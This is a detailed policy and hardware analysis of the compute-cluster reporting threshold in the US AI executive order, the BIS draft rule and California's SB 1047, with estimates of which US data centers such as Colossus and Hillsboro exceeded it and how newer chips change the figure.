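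| Format | Speed in trillions of op/s | Bit length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 66.9 | 64 | 4,282 |
| 16-bit | 989.4 | 16 | 15,830 |
| 8-bit | 1,978.9 | 8 | 15,831 |

The 64-bit score is below the limit of 4,800, but an exporter cannot choose it, because the highest score across all formats counts. The exporter must also use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its published material, and dense rather than sparse values for a chip that offers both.

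Commerce could have defined clusters the same way. The threshold would have been a total score of 1.6 billion (101,000 H100s) if the drafters meant 10^20 op/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 800 million (50,500 H100s) if they meant 8-bit. Commerce would still have had to choose between them, but an owner could not then have changed whether a cluster counted by choosing another number format.

The 2024 draft has the same formula for a multiply-and-add, D = A × B + C, and the same exclusion of sparse speeds, but it does not include a bit length. BIS did not explain the omission, which could have been deliberate or an oversight.

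One reasonable objection to using bit length is that the score treats an 8-bit operation as half as valuable as a 16-bit one, even if a developer can train an equally good model in 8-bit arithmetic. In that case, the score understates what the faster format adds. A rule based on plain operations per second in the fastest training format would count that gain in full. It would also capture more clusters each time developers learned to train with shorter numbers, which a regulator might or might not want.

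### What counted as a connection

All three definitions use the phrase "transitively connected", which covers indirect links. The drafters needed to include these because servers in a large cluster mostly communicate through switches rather than direct cables.

Lockwood describes each of Meta's clusters, for example, as 3,072 servers divided into eight pods of 384. Within a pod, all 3,072 GPUs can communicate at full speed. Between pods, the network has about one-seventh of the capacity needed for that, so if every GPU in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get only about 57 Gbit/s of its 400 Gbit/s connection.

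This figure is below both the 100 and the 300 Gbit/s conditions. If the conditions referred to the bandwidth that every chip can count on, Meta would have had eight small clusters of 3,072 H100s. The more natural reading is that they referred to the rated speed of the links, so the whole system counts as one cluster. This matches how Meta uses it. *Training large language models at scale* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on both of its 24,000-GPU systems.

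One of the two systems uses Ethernet and the other uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Meta (2024) reports 400 Gbit/s connections in both. None of the legal definitions depended on the type of network.

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits when stored as 16-bit numbers. Sending a copy would take 65 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link, 22 seconds at 300 Gbit/s and 16 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink moves data between H100s at up to 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second, so the legal conditions mattered only for the slower connections between servers.

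### What a 300 gigabit condition would have changed

The HDR generation of InfiniBand runs at 200 Gbit/s per link, and its successor, NDR, runs at 400. In its performance comparisons, NVIDIA pairs the older A100 chip with HDR and the H100 with NDR. Raising the condition from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would therefore have excluded typical A100 clusters and kept typical H100 clusters.

Few of the excluded clusters could have met the speed threshold anyway. An A100 performs about 3 × 10^14 dense 16-bit op/s, so a cluster would need about 330,000 of them to reach 10^20 op/s. Meta's earlier InfiniBand clusters had at most 16,000 GPUs. If those were A100s, together they could perform about 5 × 10^18 op/s, or 5 percent of the threshold.

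The change could have mattered more for fast chips on unusual networks. None of the definitions specified whether the figure applied to each link, each chip or each server. A server with eight 400 Gbit/s ports and one with thirty-two 100 Gbit/s ports both have a total bandwidth of 3,200 Gbit/s. If the figure applied to each server, both would pass easily. If it applied to each link, the server with the slower ports would fail even the order's condition, which required more than 100 Gbit/s. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting could have bought more of the slower links, though this would have required more equipment and a more complex network.

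BIS gave no reason in the notice for choosing 300, and said only that the Commerce Department expected to update the conditions as technology advanced. The figure falls between the two InfiniBand speeds, so BIS may have wanted to cover the current generation of hardware.

It may also have wanted a stricter network condition because it was dropping the location condition. Once machines no longer had to be in one data center, only the network determined the boundaries of a cluster. Many of a company's sites might have been connected at more than 100 Gbit/s, and a higher threshold would have meant that fewer of them counted as one cluster. This explanation fits both changes well, but nothing in the notice confirms it.

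### One building, a campus or a whole company

The order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" but did not define "datacenter", which could mean one building or a whole campus under one owner.

Suppose a company has four neighboring buildings with 30,000 H100s in each. Each building can perform about 3 × 10^19 dense 16-bit op/s, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^20. If each building is a data center, the company has four clusters, each at about 30 percent of the threshold, and nothing to report. If the whole campus is a data center and a fast enough network joins the buildings, the company has one reportable cluster.

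The BIS draft would have required this company to report the campus if links of more than 300 Gbit/s connected the buildings, however "data center" was defined. SB 1047 would have treated the campus as one cluster if the links exceeded 100 Gbit/s. California legislators had dropped the location condition by March 2024, about six months before BIS published its draft.

Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes a network design that connects up to 18,432 AI chips in a cluster the size of an entire data center building. Meta joins these clusters into larger ones that span several sites. If all the chips were H100s, one building would have a dense 16-bit speed of 1.8 × 10^19 op/s and would fall below the threshold even when measured by its sparse 8-bit speed. Six connected buildings would exceed the threshold when measured by their dense 16-bit speed.

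Without a location condition, it is hard to tell where a cluster ends. Under a broad reading, the BIS draft could have counted all of a company's AI chips as a single cluster. *Meta reveals details of two new 24k GPU AI clusters*, from Data Center Dynamics, reported that Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Together they would have a dense 16-bit speed of about 3.5 × 10^20 op/s. Reporting them as one cluster would have given the government an accurate total but little idea of where Meta could train a large model.

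The phrase "data center networking" may limit what counts as a cluster, because a long-distance link between cities is arguably a different kind of network. SB 1047 and BIS's draft regulation use the phrase without defining it, while the version in BIS's request for comments refers only to "networking".

A condition on link speed also ignores the number of links. On a literal reading, two buildings with 50,500 H100s each and a single 400 Gbit/s cable between them form one cluster at the threshold. If all the chips in one building shared the cable, each would get about 8 megabits per second, far too little for ordinary training across both buildings. If the owner instead joined the buildings with thousands of 100 Gbit/s cables, the combined machine would be much more useful but would not count as one cluster. A better condition would use the total bandwidth between the two groups of machines,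 perhaps in proportion to their computing speed.

The supercomputer definition uses a volume, 41,600 cubic feet, instead of the words "data center." The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its export rules that this volume corresponds to racks 6.5 feet tall on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors. It holds at most 400 racks of the size in the agency's example, 4 feet by 4 feet.

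That volume is far too small for a frontier AI cluster. Each of Meta's 24,576-GPU systems has 1,536 racks, according to Lockwood, and these would not fit even without aisles. Part of each system would still qualify as a supercomputer, since Meta puts 16 GPUs in a rack and 94 racks are enough to reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. A volume limit works for a threshold that low. For a cluster of 101,000 H100s at the same density, regulators would have had to allow for more than 6,300 racks and revise the limit whenever operators changed how tightly they packed their equipment.

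The order's location condition was easier to check from outside than the BIS approach. An inspector or a satellite analyst can see a building, but the government has to rely on the owner's records to learn how fast the links between two buildings are. The BIS approach, however, came closer to describing what makes separate machines useful as a single system.

The draft would also apparently have required American companies to report large enough clusters overseas. BIS applied it to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. The draft's definition of a cluster did not require the hardware to be in the country.

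### Using the cluster figure to identify customers

The order also used the cluster definition in its provisions on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The White House presented these provisions to Congress as a response to a continuing national emergency. Cloud providers would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. They would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers reported such customers to the provider, and forward those reports to Commerce.

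Under these provisions, a training run had to meet both the model threshold and the cluster threshold. This creates a problem when a customer rents part of a cluster, which does not arise when an owner reports its own hardware. For example, a customer might rent 32,500 H100s for 90 days, enough for a 10^26-operation run, in a provider's cluster of 101,000. The customer never has 10^20 op/s available, but it trains the model on a cluster with that capacity.

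The text fits the view that this run was reportable, because it refers to the cluster's capacity, not the customer's share. If the same customer had rented all of a 32,500-chip cluster, the run would not have been reportable with capacity measured in dense 16-bit operations. Two customers doing identical work could therefore have been treated differently because one rented part of a larger cluster.

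Under the location condition, a foreign customer who split a run between two data centers, both below the threshold, would also have fallen outside the definition, however large the model was. The BIS draft alone would not have closed this gap, because BIS wrote it to carry out the reporting duties in section 4.2(a), and the foreign-customer test is in section 4.2(c).

SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on cluster operators, but for all customers, American or foreign. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as a set of "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking. The full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists what an operator would have had to do when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill:

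- Record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment.
- Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
- Keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, along with the dates and times.
- Keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.
- Be able to shut down promptly any machines that were training or running the customer's models.

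The California bill's list of payment details matches, nearly word for word, one in section 4.2(d) of the order, which told Commerce to propose identity checks on foreigners who open cloud accounts through foreign resellers. Those federal checks had no computing threshold, while the bill imposed its duty only on operators whose machines met the 10^20 definition.

The bill defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, so it would cost more than $100 million at any price above about $1.43 per H100-hour. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A customer could do that much fine-tuning in 90 days on about 9,800 H100s.

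The bill set no period over which computing had to be "sufficient to train a covered model". Even a small group of chips can perform 10^26 operations given enough time. Operators would have had to choose a period, most obviously the length of the customer's contract. But a customer who renewed a short contract several times could then reach the total without any one contract being large enough. The bill required operators to repeat their checks on customers who repeatedly used sufficient computing, but this would not cover a customer whose individual uses were each too small.

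The March 2024 version of the bill also required operators to publish uniform prices and prohibited unlawful discrimination in access. The version that passed has neither rule. It set fines for operators of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. By comparison, renting the H100s for one 10^26 run would cost about $140 million.

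## Which data centers were large enough to report

There is no known public list of the clusters that owners reported to the government. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would treat everything companies submitted under its proposed rule as confidential. In September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This range covers both model developers and cluster owners, and it does not show whether anyone had a reportable cluster.

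Researchers outside the government have had to estimate the size of each cluster from company announcements, permits and satellite images. They estimate that at least six US sites exceeded 10^20 op/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic before President Trump revoked the order. Only two of the six also exceeded it in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and both had several buildings that might have counted as separate data centers.

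### The main inventory of clusters

The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the main public inventory for this period. Pilz and colleagues collected 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, they searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify systems mentioned in the articles they found. They added others from public rankings and GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand.

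To be included, a system had to have chips suitable for training AI, be on one continuous campus, and have at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest known system when it started running. Any cluster near 10^20 op/s would have been far above that minimum speed, so if one is missing, it is probably because nobody published enough about it.

Epoch AI, which maintains the data, lists dense 16-bit and 8-bit speeds in separate columns, so a reader can check whether a system meets the threshold under either interpretation of the order. The 16-bit column is 92 percent complete, but the 8-bit column is only 49 percent complete, partly because many older chips have no 8-bit mode.

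The dataset's main weakness is its low coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes about 10 percent of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15 percent of the chips that the largest companies held at the start of 2025. Coverage is higher for the most important machines, and the dataset includes about half of the systems that developers used for the 25 largest known training runs.

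Coverage also varies by owner. Pilz and colleagues think they captured about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Google says little about where it installs its TPUs, while governments publish a lot about their supercomputers. As a result, the 25 largest entries, reproduced on the web page *Power & grid demand*, include a 10,000-chip cluster owned by the startup Imbue but nothing owned by Google or Amazon.

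The starting dates also make it hard to tell which clusters existed before January 2025. Epoch AI uses the date on which it can first confirm that a cluster was operating, which is often a few months after the cluster started. A cluster dated to early 2025 could therefore have been running while the order was in force.

In March 2025, the US systems in the dataset had a combined dense 16-bit speed of 9.1 × 10^20 op/s, about nine times the cluster threshold, but only xAI's Colossus exceeded the threshold by itself. Pilz and colleagues think the true national total was five to ten times as high. If the capacity missing from the dataset was spread among clusters in the same way, the US had five to ten clusters above the threshold in 16-bit. This is probably an overestimate, because very large clusters attract more attention and are less likely to be missing.

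### Estimating capacity from satellite images

A separate Epoch AI dataset covers whole data centers, including some that belong to companies missing from the list of clusters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate a site's capacity when the owner has not disclosed it:

1. They find the buildings in satellite images and identify the cooling equipment, which often has large fans on the roof or beside the walls.
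2. They estimate from the number and size of the cooling units how much power the computers inside can draw.
3. They infer which chips the owner installed from the date the building opened and the chips the owner had recently bought.
4. They divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

In a copy of the data that Globaia (2026) published in September 2026, a site in Hillsboro, Oregon, has a computing power capacity of 180 megawatts and 123,839 H100s. The chip count is an estimate that comes from dividing the power capacity by about 1.45 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Hillsboro could therefore have anywhere from about 88,000 to 173,000 chips, even if Epoch AI is right about the type of chip.

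Opening dates are also estimates. Epoch AI judged that the last three Hillsboro buildings were operating by November 2024 partly because construction vehicles had left and employees' cars had arrived.

Epoch AI's dataset mostly includes data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it may be missing older sites that were important when the order came out. Epoch AI's method also works poorly for Amazon, whose standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

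### Sites and clusters while the order was in force

The table below combines the two datasets but is incomplete. For comparison, it includes some sites below the threshold. Where the number of chips is unknown, the table lists H100-equivalents based on dense 8-bit speed, and the 16-bit speed is assumed to be half the 8-bit speed.

| Operating by | Site or cluster | Chips | Dense 16-bit op/s | Dense 8-bit op/s | Above 10^20? |
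|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Microsoft, Goodyear, Arizona | 29,000 H100s | 2.9 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^19 | No |
| June 2023 | Microsoft, Project Osmium, Iowa | 25,000 A100s and 32,700 H100s | 4.0 × 10^19 | 8.0 × 10^19 | No |
| Late 2023 | Microsoft, Eagle | 14,400 H100s | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.8 × 10^19 | No |
| January 2024 | Google, Lancaster, Ohio | 175,000 TPUs | 3.4 × 10^19 | 6.9 × 10^19 | No |
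| March 2024 | Meta, each of two clusters | 24,576 H100s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.9 × 10^19 | No |
| June 2024 | QTS Richmond 1, Virginia, chip owner undisclosed | 67,700 H100-equivalents | 6.7 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 8-bit only |
| Mid-2024 | xAI, Colossus, Tennessee | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 8-bit only |
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 447,000 TPUs | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 | Both |
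| October 2024 | STACK NVA02, Virginia, chip owner undisclosed | 60,900 H100s | 6.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 8-bit only |
| November 2024 | Meta, Hillsboro, Oregon | 123,800 H100s | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 | Both |
| November 2024 | Google, Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 48,700 H100-equivalents | 4.8 × 10^19 | 9.6 × 10^19 | No |
| January 2025 | Microsoft, Goodyear, after expansion | 58,300 H100s | 5.8 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 8-bit only |

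None of the sites listed for 2023 reached the threshold. Microsoft's Iowa site came closest, at 80 percent of the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. It included 25,000 A100s, the same number as in the cluster that probably trained GPT-4, but these older chips supplied only about a fifth of the site's speed.

Google's Papillion site exceeds the threshold even in 16-bit because of its mix of chips. About 115,000 of its TPUs are the older v4, which has the same peak speed in 8-bit and 16-bit. The newer v5e and v5p chips are twice as fast in 8-bit. At Google's published speeds, the site totals about 1.2 × 10^20 op/s in 16-bit and 2.0 × 10^20 in 8-bit. Estimating the 16-bit figure by halving the 8-bit one would have put the site just below the threshold.

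Papillion has three buildings, though. The first held about 21,000 H100-equivalents, and the other two probably held around 40,000 each. If the order counted each building as a separate data center, none of them reached 10^20 op/s, even at dense 8-bit rates.

The site labeled NVA02, in Manassas, Virginia, avoids this problem because all of its estimated 60,900 H100s were in one building. But it exceeds the 8-bit threshold by only about 20 percent, which is well within Epoch AI's margin of error. The same is true of Richmond and Goodyear. Hillsboro and Papillion would remain above the 8-bit threshold even if Epoch AI had overestimated their capacity by a factor of 1.4, but neither would then exceed the 16-bit threshold.

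The two datasets disagree substantially about Microsoft's Goodyear site. *Power & grid demand* lists a 100,000-H100 cluster there for Microsoft and OpenAI. The site data show only about 58,300 H100s, with newer chips arriving in September 2025. The site estimate is probably better, because it follows the construction of individual buildings. Epoch AI dates the second building to January 16, 2025, four days before the order's repeal, but it interpolated this date from satellite images, so the building could easily have opened after the repeal.

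*Power & grid demand* gives no dates, but three more of its US clusters may belong to the period:

- Oracle had a cluster of 65,536 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same peak speed. It would reach 1.3 × 10^20 op/s in 8-bit and 6.5 × 10^19 in 16-bit.
- Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would match the first phase of Colossus. Some or all of these chips may be the ones at Hillsboro.
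- Tesla had 50,000 H100s in the first phase of its Cortex cluster. They come to 9.9 × 10^19 op/s in 8-bit, about 530 chips short of the threshold.

The largest known government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was also below the reporting threshold. According to Pilz and colleagues, it had 22 percent of the 16-bit speed of the expanded Colossus, or about 4.4 × 10^19 op/s.

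These figures are consistent with BIS's September 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies. At that time, three of the sites in the table were above the threshold in 8-bit: Colossus, Papillion and Richmond. In 16-bit, only Papillion was above it, and only if its three buildings counted together. An official who measured speed in 16-bit and treated each building separately could reasonably have concluded that no clusters were reportable.

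### xAI's Colossus

Colossus was closest to the kind of machine the order described. xAI built it for training at a single site in Memphis and used it to train Grok 3. Whether it was large enough to report in 2024 depended almost entirely on the number format used to measure its speed.

The first phase had 100,000 H100s. In dense 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^19 op/s

That is 98.9 percent of the threshold. In dense 8-bit arithmetic:

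100,000 × 1,979 trillion = 1.98 × 10^20 op/s

That is almost twice the threshold. Under the 16-bit interpretation, xAI would have needed about 1,100 more chips to reach it, or 139 more eight-chip servers.

The published numbers are too imprecise for an outside analyst to tell whether the first phase of xAI's cluster was above the threshold at 16-bit precision, though xAI would have known its own chip count. A company with 101,200 H100s, which would be just above the threshold, would probably also describe its cluster as having 100,000. An owner with exactly 100,000 who rounded the H100's speed from 989 trillion to 1,000 trillion op/s would get exactly 10^20.

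xAI then doubled the cluster. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* gives its later size as 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Those 200,000 chips have a dense peak of 2.0 × 10^20 op/s in 16-bit and 4.0 × 10^20 in 8-bit, so the expanded cluster passes on either count. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 megawatts of power.

xAI's 200,000-chip cluster was reportedly the fastest known in March 2025, two months after the order's repeal. xAI may not have finished the expansion while the order was in force, but the cluster would have passed the threshold at 16-bit precision with just over 1 percent of the additional chips running.

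The exact date may not have mattered, because the order covered anyone developing a large cluster as well as anyone who already had one. A company building a 200,000-chip system on a site with 100,000 chips already running would have struggled to argue that it was not developing a cluster above 10^20 op/s. BIS's proposed rule was more explicit, as it would have required quarterly reports that included activities planned for the next six months.

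### Meta's buildings as a test of "a single datacenter"

The order's location condition was easy to apply to Colossus but much harder for Meta's large H100 sites. Globaia's copy of the data shows four buildings at Hillsboro with about 31,000 H100s each. The data center company QTS developed the buildings, and Epoch AI thinks Meta probably owns the chips.

| What counts as the data center | H100s | Dense 16-bit op/s | Dense 8-bit op/s | Sparse 8-bit op/s |
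|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hillsboro building | 31,000 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 6.1 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| All four buildings | 123,800 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^20 |

Hillsboro passes the threshold in either number format if its buildings are counted as one campus and fast enough links joined them. The individual buildings pass only at the sparse 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI's data cannot resolve this. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than about 10 kilometers apart. It warns that the buildings may not share a network. Four unconnected buildings would appear in the data as one data center with 123,800 H100s, but they would not meet the order's test however "data center" is defined.

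Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s in five adjacent buildings is a better test, because the chips are part of one system. It is unclear when the cluster began operating, and it may overlap with the machines already described. The whole cluster reaches about 1.3 × 10^20 op/s in dense 16-bit and 2.6 × 10^20 in dense 8-bit. If the chips are divided equally, each building has 25,800, enough to reach about a quarter of the threshold in 16-bit and half in 8-bit.

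Counting the buildings in a cluster like this separately would have defeated the purpose of the order. Meta joined them so that it could use the chips together, and a training run is the same size whether its servers are in one building or five. The phrase "physically co-located" also fits adjacent buildings reasonably well. Meta would probably have been wise to report the cluster, although a lawyer could have defended counting each building separately.

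### Why early estimates spoke of 50,000 H100s

When the order came out, some people online put the cluster threshold at far fewer than 101,000 chips. A forum post titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* gave a figure of around 50,000 H100s, "which only two companies currently have," and credited the calculation to a Twitter user, nearcyan.

The estimate fits the H100's dense 8-bit speed, which gives 50,531 chips. The sparse 16-bit speed is the same, so whoever made the estimate may instead have meant to use 16-bit and taken the advertised sparse figure.

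The post's figure for the model threshold fits the 8-bit interpretation. It equates 10^26 operations with about 28 million H100-hours, costing around $50 million. That implies an optimistic but believable 50 percent utilization at the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion op/s, whereas the dense 16-bit speed would require 100 percent. With the post's figure, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would complete the training run in about 23 days.

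The post's statement that two companies already had such clusters is harder to support, because no single site in the first table reached 50,531 H100-equivalents in 2023. Some companies probably did reach that total across several sites. By the middle of that year, Microsoft had about 69,700 H100-equivalents at its Iowa and Arizona sites combined. The statement may therefore be mistakenly based on a company's total stock of chips rather than the size of its largest cluster.

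### Sites above the threshold in late 2026

If the order's interim test were still in force, it would cover dozens of US sites. Globaia's September 2026 copy lists 31 with between 50,531 and about 256,000 H100-equivalents in operation, all above 10^20 op/s in dense 8-bit. At least seven larger sites were also operating by the end of November. One is the original Colossus, which has about 276,000 H100-equivalents after a further expansion. The other six are much bigger:

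| Site | Hardware owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 op/s, dense 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 29 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 16 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | 13 |

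The first five figures are from Epoch AI's late November data, and the Pryor figure is from a slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's list. SpaceXAI now owns xAI's data centers.

That makes at least 38 sites. The nine named owners are Amazon, Core42, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI has not identified who owns the chips at three of the sites, all in Virginia. If performance is measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the count falls to about 28 sites and six named owners. CoreWeave, Core42 and Nebius, which rent out computing, are excluded because each of their sites is too small.

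Colossus 2 is the largest, at 29 times the threshold in 8-bit and about 15 times in 16-bit. The 8-bit figure is consistent with a September 2026 post, cited in the State of AI Report, in which Elon Musk said the site had 550,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI counts each as about 2.5 H100s, which gives roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 27 times the threshold. In 16-bit, Colossus 2 is faster than all the US systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025 combined.

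The number of sites can differ from the number of reportable clusters, for the same reason as at Hillsboro. By 2026, however, the definition of a data center mattered much less. If buildings that opened together have equal capacity, about 26 of the 31 smaller sites have at least one building that reaches 10^20 dense 8-bit op/s by itself. The exceptions are Hillsboro, Papillion, a Microsoft site in San Antonio, an Amazon site in Pennsylvania and one of the two QTS sites in Richmond.

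Some of the 38 sites may not be fully in use, but they still count because the order covered possession. For example, Epoch AI counts Core42's site at Lake Mariner, New York, as operational but notes that a drone video from May 2026 showed no movement in the cooling fans. For several of Meta's newest sites, the opening date is projected from the state of construction a few months earlier.

The true number is probably higher than 38. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It says data centers below 100 megawatts are especially likely to be missing, and many of those could pass the threshold. Nebius's site in New Jersey has the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s and uses only 50 megawatts for computing, so a similar site would need about 44 megawatts to reach 10^20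 op/s in 8-bit.

OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the largest sites but are not among the nine owners. The State of AI Report notes that Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and leases them to OpenAI, and that Anthropic has leased capacity in the original Colossus. Oracle and SpaceXAI would have had to report those clusters, unless the government decided that leasing a cluster counted as acquiring or possessing it.

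## How newer chips and multi-site training changed what the figure meant

When President Biden signed the order, an owner needed about 101,000 of the leading chips to reach 10^20 op/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which would have made the cluster larger than any known in the US in 2023. With the Rubin chips that NVIDIA sells in 2026, 25,000 are enough. If 4-bit arithmetic counts, fewer than 3,000 are enough, and they would fit in 40 racks.

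### How many chips reach 10^20

Dividing 10^20 by a chip's dense peak speed gives the number of chips in a threshold cluster:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,500 | 160,300 | – |
| H100 | 101,100 | 50,500 | – |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit op/s, and the chip's 8-bit speed applies only to whole numbers. For the GB200, NVIDIA publishes speeds for a rack of 72 GPUs and gives the 8-bit and 16-bit figures only with sparsity, so a reader has to halve them to get the dense speeds. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists the dense speeds of a single GB200 chip as 2,500 trillion op/s in 16-bit, 5,000 trillion in 8-bit and 10,000 trillion in 4-bit. The GB300 is faster only in 4-bit,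 at 15,000 trillion. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives dense speeds of 4,000 trillion in 16-bit, 17,500 trillion in 8-bit and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit.

NVIDIA's chips gained much more speed in short number formats than in long ones. A Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit and nine times as fast in 8-bit. The order did not specify a number format, and this omission became more serious because the choice of dense format changes the size of a threshold cluster by a factor of almost nine for Rubin, compared with two for the H100.

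Commerce could have reduced this effect by weighting speed by bit length, as its export rules do, but the number of chips needed to reach the threshold would still have fallen. Rubin scores 140,000 under the export formula, compared with about 15,800 for the H100, so about 11,400 Rubin chips would match the total score of 101,000 H100s.

The order's phrase "integer or floating-point" has also become more important, because NVIDIA has removed most of the 8-bit integer speed from its newest chips. A copy of the Rubin specifications on Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 250 trillion 8-bit integer op/s, one-seventieth of the floating-point speed. If only integer operations counted, a cluster would need 400,000 Rubin chips to reach the threshold. The word "or" suggests that either type of arithmetic could bring a cluster over the threshold, so an owner would have a weak case for not reporting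 a cluster because its integer speed was too low.

### Power and cost of a threshold cluster

xAI's expanded Colossus gives a rough price for a cluster of H100s. The estimates by Pilz and colleagues come to $35,000 per chip, including servers and network, and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. xAI built the system in 2024 and 2025, so using these figures for 2023 assumes that prices had not changed much.

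NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of 72, or about $108,000 per chip, including its share of the rack.

| Cluster at 10^20 op/s | Chips | Site power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,100 | 152 MW | $3.5 billion |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 76 MW | $1.8 billion |
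| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 63 MW | $2.7 billion |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 MW | $620 million |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 7 MW | $310 million |

Between 2023 and 2026, the cost of a threshold cluster measured in 16-bit arithmetic fell by only about a quarter, although its power needs fell by more than half. The price of memory, which makes up about 25 percent of the cost of a Rubin rack, is part of the reason the cost didn't fall further. The cost falls by a factor of 11 only if the 2023 cluster is measured in 16-bit and the 2026 cluster in 4-bit, and that comparison is fair only if developers have moved from 16-bit to 4-bit.

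These costs are approximate. Pilz and colleagues expect their hardware estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases. Estimates for Rubin also vary. A source told Tom's Hardware that sellers were quoting $5 million to $7 million per rack, while Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports the investment bank's estimate of $9.1 million. Across that range, the 8-bit cluster would cost between $400 million and $720 million. The rack prices probably exclude some of the network that joins the racks, whereas Pilz and colleagues include that network in their estimate for Colossus.

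Neither set of figures includes the cost of the data center building. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for a data center. At that rate, the building would add about $1.8 billion for the 16-bit H100 cluster and $170 million for the 8-bit Rubin cluster.

A company no longer has to be one of the largest in the industry to afford a cluster that meets the threshold. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site, for example, has 1.6 times the threshold speed in 16-bit format, 7 times in 8-bit and 14 times in 4-bit. NVIDIA is also working with the Japanese company Noetra on a cluster of 27,500 Rubin chips for robotics and other physical uses of AI. The cluster would exceed 10^20 op/s in all three formats.

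### Whether 4-bit speed is speed "for training AI"

The order counted capacity "for training AI", so the 4-bit column matters only if developers can train models in 4-bit arithmetic. Until recently, they used it mainly to run models that were already trained.

Training with 4-bit floating-point numbers is difficult because they have so few possible values. In the formats that NVIDIA's chips support, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Training depends on many small corrections to a model's parameters, and rounding can erase these corrections or push them consistently in one direction.

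*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a way around this using NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so the same few values can represent very large numbers in one block and very small ones in another. NVIDIA's engineers also mix the values in some blocks to spread out extreme ones, and round corrections up or down at random so that the errors tend to cancel.

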